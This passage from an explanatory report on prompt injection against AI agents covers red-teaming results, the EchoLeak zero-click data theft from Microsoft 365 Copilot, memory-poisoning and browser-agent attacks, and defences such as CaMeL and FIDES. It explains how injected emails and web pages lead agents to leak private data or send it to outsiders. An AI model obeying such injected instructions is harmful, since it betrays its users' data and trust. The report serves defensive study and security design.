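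The model versions may have differed too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, introduced a new version of Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, the company's coding agent. Sol's rise from 20.0% to 27.0% could come from the new attacks, a different version of the model, or both.

The two tests ranked the models differently, which is more revealing than the size of any one figure. Luna was slightly more resistant than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but on the outside benchmark attackers succeeded against Luna more than twice as often as against Sol. A customer choosing among the three models by the GPT-Red results would have picked the one that did worst on the outside benchmark.

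Astra's results suggest that the training worked partly because it fitted the particular attacker used in it. The chance of success within fifteen attempts can't be more than fifteen times the average chance for one attempt, so Gray Swan's 8.5% implies at least 0.57% per attempt, nearly three times GPT-Red's 0.21%. Attacks left over from competitions held months earlier therefore succeeded more often against Astra than GPT-Red, OpenAI's own specialist attacker. Some of that gap may reflect harder scenarios. But if GPT-Red's rate were the highest other attackers could achieve, a fixed set of old attacks should not have exceeded it.

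The training also helped against attacks that GPT-Red did not write. On the September benchmark, the attack success rate within fifteen attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. This roughly threefold improvement is substantial, but much smaller than the eighteenfold improvement against GPT-Red itself.

### When a larger collection of attacks made agents weaker

How well training against an automated attacker works depends on the variety of the attacks as well as their number. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November study in which a team from the University of Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang University in China and KTH in Sweden tested this directly.

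The researchers used two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Both tools had the same 560 practice tasks. For each tool, they retrained a copy of the model on that tool's successful attacks, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The last row of the table gives the result for whichever of these three attacks worked best.

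| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

The tool that looked much better at finding attacks produced the weaker defence. The researchers chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the original model, so the rates describe known weak spots rather than typical use. With so few tasks, a difference this large could arise by chance about one time in ten, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

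The researchers think repetition is at least part of the cause. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools include checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks measure differences in wording, so trivial changes to the text can satisfy them. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn little about any other.

This explains why extra attacks might add nothing, but it doesn't fully explain why the smaller collection was better. By the researchers' measure, both collections stopped adding much variety early in training. RL-Hammer's collection may have happened to contain techniques closer to those in the test.

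They also built PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking model an extra reward for using a new one. It then trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. On the same 40 tasks, attackers who revised their text over around 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10%, across three models. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%, so the training had not made it overcautious. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and how the agent learns to respond, this result alone does not show how much the variety of attacks contributed.

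OpenAI has known for some time that automated red-teamers often repeat familiar strategies. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed that earlier methods usually produced either varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both, and proposed a way to get both. GPT-Red is far larger than the tools in the November study, and practising against many improving defenders should push it towards new techniques. But a falling failure rate cannot show whether it has found them, because the rate would also fall if the attacker kept trying the same few tricks on a model that had learned to resist them.

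### Restrictions in OpenAI's products

OpenAI supplements training with several product features that either limit what a misled agent can do or involve the user before it acts.

Agents ask for confirmation before some consequential actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. This takes the user time, and it protects only those who read what they are approving. OpenAI puts the rules about when to ask in the model's instructions, so they work only if the model follows them. In the Astra card's tests of simulated office work, these rules reduced unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra made fewer mistakes without the rules, and they reduced its overall rate of unintended outcomes only from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI made these tasks difficult with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, so the results show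 how well the rules prevent accidental mistakes, but not whether an attacker could persuade the model to ignore them.

In Atlas, users can also choose logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without their account credentials. This keeps injected instructions from using those accounts, but also prevents the agent from doing legitimate tasks that need them. OpenAI recommends the mode whenever a task doesn't require signing in, and otherwise advises signing in only to the sites the task needs. Watch Mode, as Fortune (2025) describes it, keeps users aware and in control while the agent works on sensitive sites. It lets the agent do more than logged-out mode does, but requires attention from the user that an agent is supposed to save. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists both modes among the company's layers of protection, along with link checks and sandboxes that isolate the software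 an agent runs.

The link check, called Safe Url, looks for signs that the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. An attacker can hide stolen data in a web address, so that opening the link delivers it. When Safe Url detects such a transfer, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for permission, or blocks the link and tells the agent to find another way. The check also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations. OpenAI says these interventions are rare because its models refuse most of the attacks it knows about. Safe Url therefore causes ordinary users little inconvenience, and it can help even when an attack has misled the model.

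In February 2026, OpenAI began putting "Elevated Risk" labels on some features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. One example is the setting that gives Codex internet access, which developers can limit to chosen sites and types of request. The labels don't disable features, and users still decide whether to use them. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the risks of some network features, and that OpenAI will remove a label once it judges its protections good enough for general use.

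Lockdown Mode, announced at the same time, is much stricter. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off Agent Mode, Deep Research, images in responses, file downloads, live connectors and network access for Canvas, a workspace where ChatGPT can build small applications. OpenAI first offered it on enterprise, education and healthcare plans, where administrators decide who uses it, and began extending it to personal and small-business accounts in June. It is optional. OpenAI intended it for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and said most users do not need it.

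In December, OpenAI had called deterministic guarantees challenging. Lockdown Mode gets closer to such a guarantee by removing the routes through which data could leave, which doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Willison (2026) welcomed it for that reason, but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. He also quoted OpenAI's help page, which warns that injections can still appear in stored pages or uploaded files and affect the accuracy of an answer. A recruiter who uploaded the CV with the hidden line in Lockdown Mode could still get an inflated score for it.

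OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that Lockdown Mode sacrifices some usefulness. People who want an agent lose the most. The recruiter, for example, would have to give up Agent Mode altogether. On an enterprise plan, an administrator could allow a particular email app, or only certain actions within it, so that ChatGPT could still write to candidates. But allowing ChatGPT to send email would also reopen one of the routes that Lockdown Mode had closed to attackers.

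## EchoLeak, a flaw in a deployed office assistant

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's private data by sending one email to an employee. The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Misleading the model was dangerous because data had an open route out. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak. It became public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the standard catalogue of security flaws.

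### What an attacker could take

Copilot answers a question by searching the user's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, then adding whatever seems relevant to the model's prompt. According to Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), an attacker could have obtained anything in the prompt, including the chat history, the retrieved documents, and the names of the user and the organisation.

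Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to follow a link or interact with the email, though they did have to use Copilot. If they asked a question to which the email seemed relevant, Copilot retrieved the email along with the private material, and displaying the answer sent data to the attacker. The answer did not mention the email, so the victim had little reason to suspect anything.

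Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and NIST rated it 7.5 (high). Both assessments appear in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw. Microsoft and NIST both judged that the attack was easy, needed no account and no action by the victim, and seriously threatened confidential data. Microsoft scored the flaw higher because it also judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker might alter some information.

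Customers waited five months for a fix, though they did not have to install it because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) reports that Aim Security co-founder Adir Gruss considered this very slow. He thought it took so long partly because the flaw was new and Aim had to explain it to the right teams at Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then found related problems in May. As far as Ravia knows, no setting or precaution would have protected a customer in the meantime.

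There is no sign that anyone lost data. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's notice, which reported no exploitation and told customers they did not need to act. Aim Labs knew of no affected customers either, and CISA recorded no exploitation three days after the disclosure. This is reasonable evidence, but it rests largely on Microsoft, which ran the service and was best placed to look. The lack of customer complaints adds little, because a victim would have seen only an ordinary answer.

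### One change at each layer

To steal data, the attack had to deceive the model, but it also needed private files in the same prompt as the outsider's email, a filter that let the email through, and a way to send data out of the company.

Gruss considers mixing trusted and untrusted data the basic design flaw. Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted content causes the model to use private data without the user's consent. This violation is another case of Hardy's confused deputy.

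Microsoft could have prevented the loss by keeping external email out of any answer that drew on private files. The email might still have deceived the model, but the model would have had nothing confidential to pass on. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend that an assistant use only internal sources unless the user asks for external ones. They write that EchoLeak then "fails by design", yet in their table of defences they mark the same measure as failing against a zero-click leak. They ran no experiments to settle this. The restriction should work if the user never asks for both kinds of source at once, but many useful tasks need both. The recruiter's assistant, for example, could not compare a CV with the company's confidential notes on the job. Designs such as CaMeL try to keep private data and untrusted content apart with less loss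 of usefulness.

A better filter would have made the attack harder, but it could not have protected the files once an email had deceived the model, because it served only to prevent the deception. Ravia thinks such emails are inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible, and that developers lack good collections of real attacks to train a filter on.

As a last layer of defence, Microsoft could have stopped the app from loading anything from outside the company when it displayed an answer. The app did have a list of approved sites, but the list could be bypassed. Such a list protects data only if no approved site will forward a request to an unapproved one. Poireault reports that Fogel described other attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the ones the attack needed.

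A complete block on outside requests would have stopped data from leaving through them, whatever the email said or the model wrote. But data can also leave through a link that the user clicks, a tool that sends messages, or even the fact that the agent used a tool, if the attacker can observe that. Some of these routes have to stay open for the agent to be useful. Aim Labs found several versions of the attack, and the problems Microsoft discovered in May show how easily a first repair can miss something.

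Willison (2025) had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. He calls the conditions for them the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent at most two of them in a session, unless a person approves its actions. Fogel considers both rules helpful but incomplete, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the conditions. For instance, an agent that can't send data out might still delete files.

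Microsoft's notice about another Copilot flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (May 2026), has the same title as the EchoLeak notice. The title describes only the effect, so it is not evidence that prompt injection also caused this flaw.

### Microsoft's published approach

A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) explained how it defends its products against indirect injection. It tries to prevent injections, to detect those it can't prevent, and to limit the damage from those it misses. It also distinguishes deterministic defences from probabilistic ones, which only make an attack less likely to succeed.

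Microsoft tries to prevent prompt injection with carefully written system prompts and its own technique, Spotlighting. Its main detector is Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks. All three are probabilistic, and Spotlighting was among the defences that failed in the re-test by Nasr and colleagues.

Microsoft says it aims to design its systems so that a successful injection does customers no harm, and does not rely on blocking every one. Administrators can label sensitive files and keep Copilot from using them. Microsoft also blocks known ways of extracting data, and when someone reports a new one, it also looks for variants. Where neither measure is enough, it asks for the user's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

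This order of priorities is sound after EchoLeak, where the filter failed and an open route then made theft possible. But blocking known routes may leave unknown ones open, and labels protect only the files that someone has remembered to label. Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

In July 2026 Microsoft added another filter, which checks incoming email for injections before it reaches a mailbox where an AI assistant could read it. Microsoft turned this protection on by default for customers on its more expensive security plans (Microsoft, 2026). The product treats a detected injection as a high-confidence phishing attempt and quarantines the message, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). This should stop many crude attacks with little inconvenience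 to users, but it still relies on detection, and EchoLeak got past an earlier detector.

### Demonstrations on other agents

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak on a real product, and similar demonstrations became common in 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four from about ten days in July and argues that they share one underlying flaw. In one, the company Manifold Security found that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated this high severity, rising to critical if the user had let Claude act without asking. The immediate cause was a missing check in Claude for Chrome's ordinary code. Programmers can add that check, which makes this problem easier to repair than a model's tendency to treat what it reads as trustworthy.

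Another July demonstration, MemGhost, attacked the files in which some agents keep notes between sessions. Forkast reports that a single email could get an agent to save malicious instructions that influenced its later work, without the user noticing they had been saved. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on the agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software. This kind of attack is harder to clean up than EchoLeak because deleting the email does not delete the instructions the agent saved.

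Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that Zenity Labs showed attacks on five AI browsers or browser assistants at the Black Hat security conference in August. The targets included Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI had been training against its own automated attacker. An email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough for an attack, and the victim did not have to click on anything. The demonstration does not contradict Anthropic's result of no successful browser attacks, which came from a different product, Claude Cowork, with auto mode on.

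A demonstration proves that a skilled attacker could compromise a particular version of a product. The number of demonstrations is a poor guide to how vulnerable agents are on average, because it depends on how many researchers are looking for flaws, and researchers publish their successes far more often than their failures.

### Attempts on the open web

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, to find out what real attackers were doing. It looked for phrases typical of known injections and had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then people checked the results. Most matches in early searches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI agents stay away from the site.

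Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and these were unsophisticated. Some pages contained commands for AI agents to delete their users' files, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

Google reported in April that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few pages or a great many. Three months is also a short time from which to project a trend. Google nevertheless expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of the work. By August, Underhill (2026) was reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

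Google's method may also have understated how capable attackers are. A search for typical phrases will miss an injection that reads like an ordinary message, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's most successful emails were plausible lies. The archive leaves out most social media and contains no private email, so an attack like EchoLeak would not have appeared in it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also documents injections on live websites, which confirms that people are trying this outside the laboratory.

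In February 2026, Microsoft described ordinary businesses that planted instructions in AI assistants so that the assistants would later recommend their products. One method was a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Over 60 days, Microsoft counted 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, according to Automation Switch. These attempts may not all have succeeded, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. But a biased recommendation would be hard for a user to notice, and the repairs that stopped EchoLeak would not prevent it, because it does not need to send data out of the system.

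### Confirmed losses

There is much less public evidence of actual losses from prompt injection than of demonstrations or attempts. For its August 2026 list of the main risks in language-model applications, OWASP tried to compare the risks practitioners feared with the incidents on record. According to ReversingLabs, it collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Security practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten by number of incidents alone (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

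OWASP says the count is low, and understates the risk, because companies work hard to stop injections and few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried, or if victims had not noticed. Google's findings give some support to the idea that few capable attackers had tried by early 2026.

Prompt injections can also be hard to classify. OWASP's list has a separate category for the disclosure of sensitive information, which ranked second. EchoLeak was a prompt injection, but Microsoft titled it "Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and a classifier that had to choose one category might reasonably have chosen disclosure. Vulnerability databases also record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so EchoLeak has an entry despite having no known victim. A theft that nobody traced to an injected email would not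 have an entry.

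## CaMeL and limits enforced outside the model

A developer who can't stop attackers from misleading a model can still limit what a misled model is able to do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a design for this called CaMeL. It puts ordinary software between the model and its tools, and that software allows or blocks each action.

### How CaMeL carries out a request

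CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, then writes a short program to carry out the request. It never sees the emails, files or web pages that the program will handle. The quarantined model reads that material and extracts values such as names or dates, but it cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

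Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces an example from the paper. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and explains that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The planning model writes a program that finds the latest notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it to that address.
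2. The interpreter fetches the notes and stores them in a variable, a named container whose contents the planning model can't see.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the document's name and an address. The program can require the second answer to have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter stores both answers and tags them as coming from the notes.
5. The interpreter fetches the document and tags it with the people who may read it.
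6. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the recipient, the document and their tags against a policy. If the policy accepts Bob's address, the document goes to Bob.

CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and the tags are its capabilities. A capability in CaMeL stays attached to a value, whereas Hardy's gave a program permission to use a particular file. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes the tags as records of a value's sources and permitted readers. The policies are small Python functions that allow or deny a tool call.

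An attacker who can edit the notes might get the quarantined model to return a different address. They couldn't add a second email or delete a file, because the program has no step for either, but the document would go to the wrong person. Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw in Willison's 2023 dual-model design, which separates the planning model from the quarantined model in the same way but doesn't check where values came from. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes. If the policy doesn't allow that address, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user whether to send it.

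The attacker could still change the document's name instead. Bob would then receive the wrong document, provided the policy allowed him to read it.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define CaMeL's security precisely. (One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL.) Their definition amounts to this:

> Whatever the untrusted content contains, the agent makes only those tool calls that its program provides for and its policy allows.

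A program can have branches. For example, it might accept a meeting if the invitation comes from a client and decline it otherwise. A false invitation could make the agent take the wrong branch but could not add a new one, so the mistake would be harmless if both branches are.

The guarantee depends on the user's request and the tool descriptions being trustworthy, and on the interpreter working correctly. The request may not be trustworthy if the user has pasted in a stranger's text. If the planning model misunderstands the request and writes the wrong program, the interpreter will still run it.

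The first tag on each piece of data also has to be right. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) expect real deployments to fail here, because someone has to decide which parts of an email and which other programs to trust. They note that FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to tag it.

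Even when all the assumptions hold, some kinds of harm remain possible:

- **False text.** CaMeL controls actions, and its designers explicitly exclude attacks that only change what the agent writes. If the recruiter asked for a summary of a CV, a hidden line could still make the summary misleading.
- **Bad policies.** A policy that let the assistant email any address in the meeting notes would allow the theft in Bob's example. Users have to write these rules and keep them up to date. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and still finds such rules hard to think through.
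- **Careless approval.** People who receive many requests for approval tend to start accepting them all. Willison mentions that a security researcher, Troy Hunt, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Even a careful user could approve the wrong address without knowing Bob's real one.
- **Side channels.** An attacker may learn a secret from something other than the content of a message, such as whether or when the agent acts. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper demonstrates two working side channels against its own system.

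Even when the user approves the exact message, as in Dongol's email example, the timing of the message can leak information. If an injected instruction tells the agent to send private data, the monitor blocks the message unless the data is identical to the approved reply, in which case the message goes out one step early. An attacker who can observe when the message is sent therefore learns whether the private data matches the reply.

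### Several agents working together

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when one agent gives work to another. In their test, a user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants' information to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A coordinating agent got the information from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. All three ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2, with no policies on tool calls.

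The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents kept it away from their planning models, as CaMeL requires. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. That agent's planning model wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source has at least one request for which this can happen. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output.

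The evaluation covered five models, with 949 attack cases for each. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, so the zero result mainly shows that the software works. The argument that no untrusted text can reach a planning model is better evidence of security.

### How many tasks CaMeL can complete

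In CaMeL's best-known result, an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with the protection and 84% without it. The drop varies greatly between models. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports drops of 3 to 32 percentage points across the six model configurations in its main evaluation. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, according to Narisetty and colleagues. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences that change the prompt or filter text.

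Some tasks fail because the planning model has to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can look at a calendar entry and find the date, but CaMeL's planning model has to know the format in advance, so developers need to document what every tool returns.

More capable models seem to lose less performance under these restrictions. On a set of 112 professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two by less than one further point.

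### FIDES and the six design patterns

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which gives the planning model more flexibility. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything made from several pieces gets the most cautious combination of their labels. For example, if the recruiter and the finance director may read the salary budget, and the recruiter and the hiring manager may read a CV, only the recruiter may read a summary of both. The summary also counts as untrusted, because a stranger wrote the CV.

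Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted data in variables, but it lets the planning model read their contents when needed. After that, the software treats all the model's decisions as potentially influenced by an attacker and restricts its later actions. The recruiter's assistant could read an unexpected email and change its plan, but might then need approval to send a reply. FIDES can also limit a quarantined model to restricted answers, such as yes or no, which gives an attacker much less room to influence the planner.

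FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it ran with suitable policies. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded against every planner tested, including FIDES, so the agent still needed rules about what it could do with the hidden data.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues sets out six ways to restrict an agent. CaMeL is an example of one of them, the "code-then-execute" pattern.

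| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Responding to anything it retrieves |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted content | Changing the plan in light of what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Details that don't fit the permitted answer, and comparisons between full documents |
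| Dual model | The model with tools handles untrusted text only through variables it can't open | Making open-ended decisions based on the text |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before the software handles any data | Steps that nobody could anticipate |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's wording before the model writes its reply | Later use of details in the request |

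These patterns protect against different attacks. Plan-then-execute would stop a calendar entry from making an assistant send an extra email, but the entry could still change the wording of an email the user asked for. Context minimisation mainly protects against instructions in the user's own message, such as a customer's attempt to talk a sales chatbot into a discount.

### AutoDojo

The re-test by Nasr and colleagues left out designs like CaMeL. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with adaptive attacks, including four of this general kind. The attacker was a language model whose only feedback was how often each injected text succeeded. It had six rounds to improve its text for each target and was not told which defence it faced.

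The four defences limit actions in different ways. Progent sets rules for which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. DRIFT plans the agent's steps and has a model check for departures from the plan. ROPE blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted content, such as a payment recipient found in an email. CaMeL ran with its designers' own code and policies.

The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model that is easy to attack. The last two columns show the share of 389 attack cases in which the attacker achieved their goal.

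| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adaptive attacks greatly weakened PIGuard and DataFilter, which filter text, but not Progent, ROPE or CaMeL. The attack success rate against DRIFT more than doubled, probably because DRIFT relies on a model's judgement while the agent is working.

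Adaptive attacks succeeded against CaMeL in at most 1.8% of cases on any of the five models tested. The highest rate was on GPT-5.4-mini, where all seven successes came from the travel tasks. Yu and colleagues note that one attack goal in those tasks requires only text, not a tool call. If that goal accounts for the seven successes, CaMeL's guarantee did not cover them.

CaMeL also reduced task completion more than any other defence tested on four of the five models. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, completion fell from 89.5% to 38.6%. Most of the models were small or old, so the drop might be smaller on a leading model.

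The low attack success rates also have limitations. The attacker had only six rounds, and an attacker who knew the policies might look for mistakes in them. The attacker also had to produce new text, even when an existing attack would have worked better. Each figure comes from a single run. Ma and several of the same colleagues also developed ROPE.

The risk also depends on how much the user leaves to outside content. When the user told GPT-4o-mini to do whatever a document asked, adaptive attacks got past the three strongest filters in 46% to 54% of cases. An attacker could present the malicious task as an ordinary item in the document, with nothing that looked like an injected command. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of request on the main models, partly because they often allowed only reading when the request named no action.

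### Small tests of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They used eight user tasks from each of three groups in AgentDojo and ran the test three times. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then wrote an adaptive attack that presented the malicious action as already authorised, to try to make Progent's policy-writing model permit it. That attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases.

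An adaptive attack should not do worse than a fixed one, because the attacker could reuse the fixed text. Narisetty and colleagues think their gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. The 2.6% success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. In one of the three groups of tasks, no attacks succeeded even without Progent, which lowered all the averages. In the other two groups, the average success rates were about 39% without Progent, 6% with it and 4% under the adaptive attack.

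With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of user tasks under the fixed attack, down from 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for a company that is developing security tools of this kind, and they call their results preliminary.

Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a different model and found a similar attack success rate of 5.6%. Of the 16 successful attacks, 12 came from two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the recipient's account, so a policy based on the request could not tell the real account from an attacker's. Yu and colleagues' own system, NOMOS, allows payments only to accounts the user has named or paid before. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in one of the two bill-payment tasks it also blocked the legitimate payment, because the account number appeared only in the bill.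 The evidence available to the software is the same for a genuine new account as for a false one, which is a practical example of the dilemma that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described.

### A result against these designs and a result for a filter

*INFUSE* (2026) applied CaMeL's main idea to agents that run commands on a computer, using a fixed policy based on the user's request. Attack success stayed about the same. The study limits this conclusion to its simplified version, which left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. The result still matters for coding agents, because a tool that can run almost any command is hard to restrict with a simple rule.

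*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports a better result for a simpler protection, the filter that let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. A chatbot had three secrets in its system prompt, and an adaptive attacker tried to extract them through conversation. The filter blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. Without it, all the other defences combined still leaked fragments of the prompt in 23 of 5,000 attacks, though the fragments did not include the secrets.

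The filter had an easy task because it had the exact text to look for, whereas an agent with access to a mailbox has no complete list of the sentences it must keep private. The study also measured leaks by searching for matching text, much as the filter did, so a reply that revealed a secret in different words or another form could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The chatbot had no tools, so the test didn't cover harmful actions. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

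### Claims about what a deceived agent can do

For most earlier defences, the claim was that the model would notice the attack or ignore it. A developer who uses CaMeL or FIDES can instead claim, for example, that even a deceived assistant can't send a private document to anyone outside the company. Stated as a full robustness claim, this would have a success rate e of zero and an unlimited attacker's budget B, but "success" would cover only the actions that the policy forbids.

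This claim is stronger but covers fewer harms. It's also easier to check, because a reviewer can read the policy and test the interpreter without having to anticipate every way an attacker might phrase an email. The interpreter could still have ordinary bugs, but programmers can fix those without making a language model immune to deception.

The main objection is that people want general-purpose agents because they don't know in advance what the work will involve. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planning model can't write the full program until it has read the list. Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem for these designs is tasks in which untrusted content has to lead to an action.

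The evidence for the objection is strong. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended work in shopping, coding and everyday tasks, Progent reduced GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of that test because it would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks, but they cite an earlier evaluation in which it completed none of the benchmark's tasks with any model. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) also notes that developers have to build a similar design separately for each application. ROPE reduced GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on AgentDyn only to 43.3%, so the drop in completed tasks depends heavily on the kind of restriction.

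Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, accept that such designs can reduce task completion by up to 30%, but argue that the usual comparison is unfair. Many real agents already stop to ask a person before taking important actions. If software can show that an action is safe, the agent doesn't need to ask. In their tests, basic controls of this kind reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model about the policies, reduced approvals further.

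Prudentia also lets the user approve a piece of content instead of each action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once and let the agent do all ten. This saves time, but a user who misses an injected instruction in the email approves that too. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only in tests without attacks, and assumed that people would approve the actions needed for successful tasks. Their results show that limits can make an agent more independent in ordinary use, but not that people will approve the right things during an attack.

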